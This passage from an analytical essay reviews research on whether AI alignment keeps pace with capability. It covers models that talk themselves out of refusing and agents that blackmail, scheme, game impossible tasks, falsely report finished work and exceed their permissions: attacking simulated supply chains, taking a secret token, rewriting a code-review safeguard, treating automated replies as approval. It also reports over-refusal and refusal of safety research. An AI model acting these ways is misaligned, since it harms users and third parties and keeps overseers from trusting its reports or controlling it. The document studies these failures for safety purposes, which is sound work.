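Companies often update a model several times. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, imitated this by training small Mistral and Llama models on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. They then tested the models on 240 plainly worded harmful requests. On average, harmful compliance rose from 52% to 69% for Mistral and from 6% to 34% for Llama. Every order made both models less safe, but Llama's final rate ranged from 20% to 52% depending on the order, and the worst results came when science questions were last.

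Llama also became less cautious about harmless requests that look dangerous, refusing 72% of a difficult set of them before the training and 12% afterwards. Part of what it lost was therefore excessive caution. The training seems to have weakened its general tendency to refuse as well as whatever judgement lay behind its refusals.

The models' average scores on tasks from earlier in the sequence fell by no more than 2.3 points, while harmful compliance rose by 17 points in Mistral and 28 in Llama. This comparison is rough because the scales differ and the safety training came before the other tasks. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) made a more direct comparison by training models on pairs of tasks in both orders. Those models forgot more of the earlier task when it was a safety task than when it was a capability task.

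That is the closest the retraining experiments come to the asymmetry the thesis predicts, but it may have an ordinary cause. Maths and science questions exercise many of the same skills, so training on one can help preserve the other, but a data set with no harmful requests gives the model no practice in refusing. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) locates the damage in a refusal-producing mechanism on the output side of the model, and argues that this would explain why refusals are easy both to lose and to recover.

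### Models that argue themselves out of refusing

Further training can also make a model less safe without making it forget its safety training. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can make one by further training a safety-trained chat model on maths, science or code. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found that many such models then generate made-up reasons in their chain of thought for helping with harmful requests.

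Nine open-weight reasoning models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters gave harmful answers between 60% and 95% of the time when tested on 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. The models they were made from did so less than 5% of the time. The nine included s1.1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Nvidia's Nemotron and smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

In one case, a user asks how to steal customers' card details from a shop. The model writes in its chain of thought that this is a problem, then that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and it answers. In other cases, the chain of thought treats the request as being for a story or for education. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and they found it in 20% to 60% of the cases where a model gave a harmful answer. The remaining cases must have some other cause, which may include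 simple forgetting of the safety training.

The headline rates include every answer that scored above 1 out of 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 2 could mean a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. Qi and colleagues counted only answers that scored 5, so the percentages in the two experiments aren't comparable. The rise from under 5% is still large, because the same threshold was used for the original models.

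These models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the requests, they correctly labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model identified the request as harmful or illegal in its chain of thought before making an excuse to comply. The excuses did not come from the reasoning data either. The s1.1 models had trained on only about 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found that none contained the phrases that commonly introduced an excuse.

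To explain this, they looked for two directions in the internal activity of the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model, one tracking its readiness to comply and the other how harmful it perceives a request to be. Reasoning training had made the model much readier to comply before it began its chain of thought. Each excuse then increased compliance further and lowered the perceived harm. When the researchers made the model rewrite a sentence until the excuse was gone, neither measure changed much. When they artificially raised perceived harm after an excuse, the model refused more often. This is good causal evidence that the excuses matter, although it comes mainly from one small model.

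The excuses also work as ordinary jailbreaks. Yong and Bach attached some of them to harmful requests and got past the safeguards of the original Qwen model and of models from other developers. In that sense, s1.1 had produced a way around safety training that nobody had given it, though it did so to answer a user's question rather than to pursue an aim of its own.

Thinking before answering may account for only part of the damage. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3 models that let users turn thinking on or off without changing the weights. Turning it on increased unsafe answers at all four model sizes, but by only 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. The much larger increases that Yong and Bach found may therefore come mostly from the training, at least where it included no safety data.

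Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B on its original data plus 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of performance in maths or science. A Llama model's rate fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. The retrained s1.1 model was weaker against jailbreaks. Three kinds of attack succeeded 14% to 17% of the time and a varied collection of jailbreaks about 20% of the time, down from between 85% and 92% without the safety data.

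After the repair, the excuses still appeared in the reasoning behind about 37% of the model's safe answers, but the model refused anyway. Yong and Bach attribute this to lower compliance. A developer who looked only at final answers would miss how often the model's reasoning had started to justify complying.

### When retraining results bear on the thesis

Someone with access to a model's weights can overwrite its safety behaviour by deliberately retraining it. The claim that capabilities outrun alignment is about new situations, so it is compatible with this but doesn't depend on it. A model fine-tuned to give harmful answers has learned the opposite of its safety training, and it may apply what it learned even in familiar situations. Further training can also remove capabilities, as it did when the supervised models in Kabir and Tiganj's experiment lost their ability to do maths.

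Qi and colleagues infer that safety training makes only fairly superficial changes, because ten examples were enough to undo it. This would support the premise that trained rules are shallow, but how easily a habit can be overwritten differs from how widely it applies while it lasts. A model could refuse harmful requests in every language and format, then lose the habit after brief hostile training.

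Accidental loss is more relevant to the claim than deliberate loss, because nobody is trying to make the model break the rules. Its cause also resembles the one in Soares's argument. Training on code penalizes mistakes in code but not a drift away from refusal, so it can make a model more capable and less safe at the same time. Developers who keep training for capability have many chances to cause this. If such training sets off the sharp left turn, safety loss from fine-tuning on harmless data is a small-scale precedent for one part of it.

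It is a precedent for only one part because the models failed to refuse other people's requests but did not acquire goals that their developers hadn't intended. Most of the experiments with harmless training data also used small open-weight models and usually added no safety data during fine-tuning. A large developer that tests its model after each stage would notice a jump in harmful answers from 5% to 80% and could act on it.

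Latif and colleagues examined a more realistic training sequence in OLMo 3, whose developers publish versions of the model from successive stages of training. On one test, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests. The ordinary assistant's rate was lowest after supervised training, at 3.0%, and ended at 3.9% after two further stages. On another test, its rate rose from 4.8% to 9.8% over those two stages. The reasoning version ended at 7.6% and 15.3% on the two tests, although reasoning was not the only difference in its training. Later training eroded some of the model's safety, but far less than in the experiments where nobody tried to preserve it.

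### Whether developers can put safety training last

One reply is that developers can finish the capability training first and then repeat the safety training. This order would solve the problem if a model best retains its most recent training.

Some evidence favours training models for safety after they have learned a capability. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, models trained in that order largely kept the capability. The same approach has worked on behaviour other than refusals, and on much larger models. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a joint experiment with OpenAI on covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to read and reason about principles against such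 behaviour before it acted. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%.

According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the experiment, the researchers started with finished models that customers were already using and added this training on top. The safety training therefore came last, and it dealt with what a model does as an agent, which is closer to the thesis than refusals are. Apollo Research adds that the training did not eliminate covert actions and that models increasingly recognize such tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they recognize a test.

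In other experiments, safety was only partly restored, or restoring it had drawbacks. When Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%. Doubling the number of safety examples did not lower it further. They point out that the original model had learned from human feedback, while their repair used only demonstrations. Yong and Bach may have got a better result with 50 examples partly because their examples gave the reasoning behind each refusal.

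Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had more success at preventing harmful answers, but their models became too cautious. They mixed 500 safety examples, most of them refusals, into the data for every new task. Mistral's harmful compliance fell from 52% to 1%, but its refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous rose from 13% to 66%. A gentler method trained the model to match its original output probabilities on the same examples. This kept both rates near their starting points, at 47% and 18%, so it preserved the original model's weaknesses along with its safety. Neither method much reduced performance on the new tasks, so a developer who checked only those tasks would not have noticed the extra refusals.

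A final round of safety training may also miss situations that its examples don't cover. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, summarize an experiment at Anthropic in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved in unrelated ways. According to one reader's published notes on Anthropic's paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, later training on human feedback did not fully stop the misbehavior when the models worked as agents, which left them misaligned in some contexts but not others. If those notes are accurate, repeated safety training can still leave the kind of gap between capabilities and alignment that the thesis describes.

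The developer also does not always control which training comes last, since companies adapt models to their own work after the developer has finished. The thesis raises a problem of timing, because repeating safety training helps only if people notice the loss while they can still retrain the system. That condition is not met in Krakovna and colleagues' version of the sharp left turn.

### Systems that keep learning in use

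A system that learns while it works has no final stage of training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models trained on data they had generated themselves became less safe, even when that data contained nothing explicitly harmful. It proposes a short round of safety training afterward as a remedy. If a system never stopped learning, developers would have to keep repeating that round or check each change before it took effect.

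Agents can also learn without any change to their weights, by rewriting their standing instructions, memory or tools. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, tested this with three recent models acting as personal assistants. The agents first did ordinary tasks and could revise their files in response to feedback. The researchers then stopped the revisions and gave the agents new tasks, each of which could be completed safely. In one case, an agent had adopted a rule that was useful for an earlier task, then followed it in a later one and disclosed access information that the recipient did not need.

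The agents that revised themselves completed more tasks than unchanged copies in all but one comparison, but in every comparison the researchers also found safety failures that they traced to the revisions. This is close to what the thesis describes, because the agents' own learning made them both more capable and less safe, and nobody asked for the harm. However, some of the failures may come from a lack of competence, since they include invented facts and information shared in the wrong setting.

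The results can't show how often such failures would happen in ordinary use. No attacker gave the agents hostile instructions, but Das and colleagues searched for failures much as an attacker would, using a program that repeatedly rewrote the tasks to find cases in which the revised agent failed and the unchanged one did not. They had also kept only safety tests that an unchanged agent passed at the outset. This selection partly explains the unchanged agents' perfect record and the size of the gap between them and the revised agents.

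## Tests in which nobody attacks the model

Researchers can change a model's situation without writing a deceptive prompt or altering its weights. These experiments bear more directly on the claim that capabilities outrun alignment than jailbreaks or retraining do. The clearest one uses a simple video game.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents saw only the screen's pixels, and their only reward was ten points for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorizing one route.

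During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the agents had learned to go right. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, agents that reached it kept going right all 114 times.

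An agent that dies or gets stuck in the new levels has failed to generalize its capability, while one that runs skilfully to the end without the coin has kept its capability but pursued the wrong goal. To define this difference formally, Langosco and colleagues compute two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is the path's probability averaged over agents that each pursue some goal, and the second, p_dev(τ), is its probability averaged over policies that pursue none. They classify a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

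The calculation is practical only in tiny worlds. In a small grid, goal-directed agents were about eight million times more likely than policies without a goal to take a path to where the goal used to be. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved, the method gave only about a 7% probability that it was pursuing a goal.

The score alone would not have revealed the problem, because a developer might have thought the agent was just a mediocre player. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, because an agent running right often bumps into it. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, and the small difference may come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

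This test is the cleanest small model of the thesis because it excludes almost every other explanation. The reward was correct, so the agent didn't learn from a bad incentive. It stayed competent, and nobody wrote a hostile input or retrained it. But in Soares's story the system's own growing abilities create the new situation, while this agent gained no new abilities. The researchers, who knew where to look, created the situation by moving the one object whose position training had left ambiguous.

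Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, where the agent had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese had always been in the top right corner during training. When the researchers varied its position within a wider area, the agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

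Varied training data helps when developers know which feature of the world will change, but it helps less in the situations Soares is concerned with, which nobody has thought of yet.

### Refusals that don't carry over to tools

A simple way to change a language model's situation is to give it tools. Two benchmarks from 2024 suggested that chatbots often stop refusing harmful requests when they have them. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents*, Kumar and colleagues collected 100 harmful tasks and found that models which refused them in chat often attempted them when operating a web browser. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko and colleagues gave agents with tools 110 plainly malicious tasks, and several leading models complied without a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 refused only about 1% of the time. The failure is not inevitable, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85%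 of the time.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap more directly in five open-weight models. They wrote matched versions of each request, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools such as wire transfers, patient records or a system for changing grades. They used 20 fixed rules to determine whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it left out a required approval. For the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, they counted how often the same model made an unsafe call when it had tools.

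| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call on a request it had refused in chat | The same, with a safety reminder in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

The first two columns of results average over three kinds of system prompt, one of which encouraged the model to use its tools.

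Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools less than the other models on harmless requests, so its low rate may be mainly because it seldom acted, which is a failure of capability that happens to protect the user.

Gupta and colleagues examined whether the internal direction that accompanies refusal could explain the unsafe tool calls. The direction was less active in four of the five models when tools were available, and low activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the activity worked mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. In most models it prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls, so the reduced activity explains only part of why they happen.

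The prompts for models with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording changed along with the situation. A model that refuses a request may comply when someone rephrases it, even in chat, so the different wording probably accounts for some of the measured gap. It is unlikely to explain all of Qwen's 52%.

In all these experiments, the person making the request has a harmful aim but asks for what they want without attacking the model. The safeguard fails because safety training concentrated on written answers. This mismatched generalization appears without anyone searching for a weak spot, so it is better evidence than most jailbreaks that capabilities outrun alignment. The evidence still concerns a model's willingness to help somebody else do harm.

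### Harm that nobody requested

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the source of the blackmail cases in MIRI's memo, Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models without a malicious user. They placed the models in fictional companies, gave them ordinary business goals and let them read and send email. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the company's messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. Telling models not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

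A summary of the experiment, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), attributes the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, so incompetence doesn't explain it well. The summary adds that Anthropic, where the work took place, knew of no such case in real deployments at the time.

The scenarios left the models few options besides failing at their goal or doing harm. They also put the compromising information close to the threat, which made blackmail an obvious option. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The 96% is therefore a rate for one carefully arranged situation, and we can't convert it into a rate for office work. But the result does show that a model trained to be harmless could choose a serious harm because it served a goal, without any hostile instructions.

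In other staged tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found no confirmed sabotage by GPT-5 or three Claude models (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The tests simulated an AI company in which the model assisted with research and had opportunities to sabotage work on safety. Two of the Claude models often openly refused to take part in some of the safety research, which is a separate problem from sabotage.

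### Anti-scheming training in new situations

Schoen and colleagues tested more directly whether alignment training generalizes. They trained o3 not to scheme, then tested it in more than 180 environments deliberately chosen to differ from the training data. In these, a model could, for instance, secretly break a rule or underperform on purpose. The training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4%.

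The rate fell from 13% by a factor of about 30, when it should have stayed close to 13% if alignment training affected only the situations it covered. This is good evidence that honesty training can carry over to unfamiliar tasks, at least in a model of o3's ability. It doesn't show what would happen if the same model later became much more capable, the case Soares and Yudkowsky worry about.

### Tasks with no honest solution

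Developers now publish many such tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. A common one measures reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend. The tester sets a coding task that has no honest solution and counts how often the model rigs the result instead of reporting that it cannot solve the task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) included a test of this kind, in which the model rigged results less often than the company's previous model did.

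OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a harder version of this kind of test, based on hacking. OpenAI took the most difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden "flag". It planted a second flag in the surrounding test software, which the model should leave alone. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, its more capable successor, never did. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs, so there were many failed runs in which it might have cheated.

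OpenAI says it built no training exercises to match this test, although it had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. If so, what the model learned from those penalties generalized to this test. Several of OpenAI's other tests had similar results.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked its command | 5% | 0% |
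| Looked for a way past a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted target during a hard hacking problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in a simulated workplace | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The workplace test ran without the instructions that normally tell the model when to ask for approval. With those instructions, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%.

The more capable model broke its rules less often, which is the opposite of the trend the thesis predicts. But OpenAI had worked hard on Astra's alignment between the two releases, starting with the pretraining data. The comparison shows that this work outpaced the gain in ability on these tests, but not what the same gain would have done without it.

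### The September 2026 simulation

A test by AISI suggested the opposite. AISI tested whether OpenAI's models would go beyond their assigned target in a hard hacking exercise. The exercise took place in a simulated environment where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Other language models generated the results of every action, so nothing could reach a real system.

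In some test runs, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, planting malicious code in simulated open-source projects that other people's software relied on. It invented identities to deceive developers, and in some runs it first made legitimate contributions to gain their trust. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) puts the share of runs in which Astra completed such an attack at 29.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never completed one. GPT-5.5 took a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

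AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Those classifiers are separate filters, so switching them off left the model itself unchanged and does not count as adversarial removal. The figures describe what Astra was inclined to do, and a customer using the filtered product should see much less of that behaviour.

In a subset of runs that OpenAI describes as more likely to lead out of bounds, Astra always considered in its reasoning what the exercise allowed. It often asked for permission and got only an automated message in reply. Sometimes it treated that message as approval, even after recognizing that no person had sent it. In other cases, according to Eastern Eye, Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Yong and Bach found similar excuses in reasoning models that reasoned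 their way out of refusing.

The behaviour was much rarer when the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly. The system card, published earlier the same month, reports it in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is well below the later 29.2%, perhaps because the two figures come from different versions of the test or count different things. If Astra had a settled aim that its rules obstructed, the wording should have made less difference. It seems instead to have read its permissions far too broadly, which is also how OpenAI explains most misbehaviour in its coding agents.

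The rise from Sol to Astra is hard to interpret because completing a supply-chain attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra has far more skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a later test of ability in which the assigned task was to break into a hardened simulated network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In the September simulation, Sol may have been about as willing as Astra to leave the permitted area but less able to finish the attack.

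That possibility would still support the thesis, because if a model's respect for its limits stays the same while its abilities grow, the harm it can do by ignoring them grows too. But it would mean that alignment had failed to keep up, which is a weaker claim than that it had stopped working. A test would have to count attempts as well as completed attacks to distinguish between these claims. AISI did find that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activity more often than the older models, which suggests that some of the increase was in willingness.

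Astra therefore looked better than Sol in OpenAI's hacking test and worse in AISI's. In both tests, the model had a difficult exercise and an opportunity to cheat. In OpenAI's, the opportunity was a planted service close to the target, much like the one in an incident that OpenAI had recently investigated. In AISI's, it was the software supply chain on the open internet. One explanation is that training against cheating carried over to situations resembling known failures but not much further. That would be a gap in generalization, but two tests are too few to establish it.

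### Whether a staged test is an attack in disguise

Researchers who keep writing scenarios until a model misbehaves are searching for a failure, much as an attacker does. Suppose they write 50 scenarios, and the model behaves well in 49 of them and misbehaves 30% of the time in the last. A paper about the last scenario will report a rate of 30%, although the average over all 50 is 0.6%.

OpenAI says that it "deliberately designed and repeatedly revised" one test to elicit misbehaviour between agents. In it, an agent doing a browsing task could find a message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed them 52% of the time and Astra never did. The honeypot test used only the hardest problems. The rates from these tests therefore don't estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, and OpenAI doesn't claim that they do.

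Selection can also distort a comparison between models. If developers build a test around an older model's failures, that model will do badly on it almost by definition, and a newer model with different weaknesses will look better even if it is no safer overall. OpenAI makes this point about its jailbreak tests, for which attacking programs wrote prompts designed to beat earlier models. The same effect may make Astra look better than it is in the honeypot test, which followed an incident involving earlier models.

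Researchers can limit the problem by fixing the scenarios and the scoring in advance and reporting every result, as Gupta and colleagues did with their 2,304 prompts. They can also construct tests after a model has finished training, as OpenAI did with two of its tests of Astra, on blocked commands and on warnings. Astra could not have learned the answers in training, although OpenAI still chose what to test.

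A better protection is to sample real situations, as OpenAI's deployment simulations do. For Astra's release, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's past coding tasks with both Sol and Astra. A monitoring model checked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's, or about one in 740 and one in 1,600. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read the company's messages without asking for permission. In another, Astra rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go into production.

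Nobody searched for those cases, so they are the best evidence here of how often a current model oversteps without provocation. But most of them involve familiar situations, because the tasks came from one company's engineers doing the kind of work these models are trained for. OpenAI cautions that outside customers will use Astra differently. Sampling ordinary work removes the researchers' influence but also most of the novelty that the thesis is about, so for now anyone who wants to study unusual situations has to construct them.

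Researchers learn more from constructed scenarios when they vary one detail at a time, because they can find out whether a failure depends on a single odd phrase or persists across a family of situations. When AISI explicitly ruled out the internet, it learned something about why Astra had misbehaved. Apollo Research did something similar in a simulated study of AI welfare, described in the system card. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In a further 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none.

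Unlike a jailbreak, a test scenario doesn't have to give the model a harmful aim, even if the scenario was found by search. In Lynch and colleagues' tests and in AISI's simulation, the researchers supplied pressure and an opportunity, and the model came up with the idea of using blackmail or a fake identity.

### Models that recognize a test

Staged tests may instead make models look safer than they are. Models often notice that a situation is artificial, and they may behave better when they think someone is checking. AISI calls this evaluation awareness and treats it as a key problem for tests of alignment.

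Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the blackmail scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. This comparison can't establish cause, because the runs that looked more like tests might have differed in other ways. Schoen and colleagues manipulated the models' awareness of being tested and found that awareness reduced covert actions, while removing it increased them. They say they can't rule out that test awareness explains part of their training's success.

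Models' awareness of being evaluated appears to be increasing. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had only three days for testing.

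OpenAI's replay of staff tasks suffers less from this problem, since the conversations were real. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. A judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The improvement in this test is probably genuine, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour the monitor can detect.

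All these counts depend on what a model writes in its reasoning. Astra is less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information there, and it can do more than they could without writing out any reasoning. A model that recognized a test but didn't mention it would count as unaware, so the stated rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and it sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it had worked out that they were fake, the 29.2% is weak evidence of what it would do on a real network. AISI considers this the main limitation of the result and has been running further experiments on it.

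A model can be wrong about what is real, which weakens this excuse. According to the system card, models from other developers had stated in past security incidents that parts of their surroundings were simulated, and then acted against real targets. In an earlier cyber test, AISI reports, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. A model that behaves well only when it believes the stakes are real is unsafe whenever it mistakes a real situation for a simulated one.

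The most awkward possibility for the thesis is that models get better at recognizing tests as their other capabilities improve. The systems the thesis concerns would then also be the best at noticing staged situations. In response, AISI has built a tool that simulates more realistic deployments, based on the open-source program Petri. Souly and colleagues also measured whether models could tell the tool's simulations from real use, so that testers would know how far to trust a good result.

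## Failures seen in deployed and internal systems

A failure in real use is harder to explain away as a reaction to an artificial test. Since 2025, several have come to light in public chatbots, in agents doing long tasks, and in security tests whose agents reached real companies' computers. In some of those security tests, the models believed they were still in an exercise, so these cases share some of the problems of staged scenarios.

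### Chatbots used by the public

In July 2025 the public version of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, started calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks. According to MIRI, xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated. xAI had not asked for hateful remarks, but some users may have encouraged them, since Musk has described Grok as "too eager to please and be manipulated".

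Grok treated a narrow permission as a much wider one, and the condition about evidence did not restrain it. In that sense, its safety training failed under a new instruction. But the instruction came from the developer, and a chatbot that obeys too readily is not pursuing an aim of its own. Musk also complained that changing the instructions did not solve Grok's problems, which he thought lay in the underlying model. If he is right, part of the cause came before safety training. xAI later ordered Grok not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial subjects. MIRI reasonably takes such patches as a sign that developers have limited control, but the patches are little evidence of whether capabilities generalize further than alignment.

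Chatbots that feed users' delusions are a more widespread problem. MIRI cites cases in which chatbots told people to stop taking their medication or encouraged suicide. It also cites *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for which Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed millions of AI conversations. They estimated that each day about 76,000 conversations have a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality and about 300,000 involve severe user vulnerability.

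MIRI calls these figures conservative, but the first counts conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, not people who became deluded, and one person may have many such conversations. The second describes the state of the user, who may be vulnerable even when the chatbot behaves well. The rate also depends on how many conversations people have, since 76,000 a day would be about one in 1,300 if the daily total were 100 million and about one in 13,000 if it were a billion.

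Classification errors matter a great deal when the behaviour is this rare. A count on this scale has to rely on software to classify conversations. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, it would produce about 50,000 false alarms among 100 million conversations, enough to account for most of the 76,000.

Most of these users presumably weren't trying to make the chatbot fail. Counting cases by conversation length would help separate two possible causes. A habit of flattery should appear in the first few messages, while safeguards that weaken over time should matter mainly in long conversations.

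### Agents that oversell their work

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, described a less dramatic kind of failure in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had been giving large, difficult projects to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They often stopped early and claimed to have finished, or played down problems in their work. On very hard tasks, they frequently cheated without making that clear.

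Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that it could be interrupted while running. The model wrote new versions of most of the program's functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model added no interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they checked had not changed. In its summary, the model described the old code as a way of keeping the program compatible. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really made the change, it said it had not.

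One model ran a script to set up some new machines, saw it report errors, and still told Greenblatt that the job was done. Another model merged several attempts at improving a score, one of which had succeeded by blatant cheating. It did not mention the cheating, and Greenblatt wasted time on the result. When he asked about cheating, the model identified it immediately.

Nobody provoked these failures, and Greenblatt was trying to prevent them. He told the models to be thorough and gave them a checklist to complete before they stopped. He then blocked them from stopping until they said they had completed it, which they sometimes did falsely. Having a second model review the work helped, but the first model's misleading write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer. These were the models ordinary customers use, though Greenblatt often ran them in software he had set up to keep many agents working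 unsupervised.

Greenblatt uses AI on unusually hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and he expects fewer problems in everyday programming with a person watching. His evidence comes mostly from two models, although he has heard similar complaints from others and expects the problem to be wider. On some kinds of task he saw cheating well over half the time, but he doesn't know how far that figure applies elsewhere. In many of his examples, he can't tell how much of the problem comes from misalignment and how much from lack of ability.

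He thinks the models have picked up a loose collection of habits that make work look successful, which he calls "apparent-success-seeking". He does not claim that they have coherent bad goals or want to sabotage anyone's work, and he has not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. Apparent-success-seeking might also help explain why some users come to believe that they and a chatbot have made a great discovery. But he suspects that much of that problem, especially with older models such as GPT-4o, came from the chatbot playing along with the user's mood.

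Greenblatt's account is also a reason to be careful with reports that alignment is improving. In his experience, misbehaviour is most common on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and that limit moves with each new model. A fixed set of tests may therefore show progress even if behaviour on the hardest tasks has not improved. He notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models.

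### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigate on its premises with Greenblatt. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

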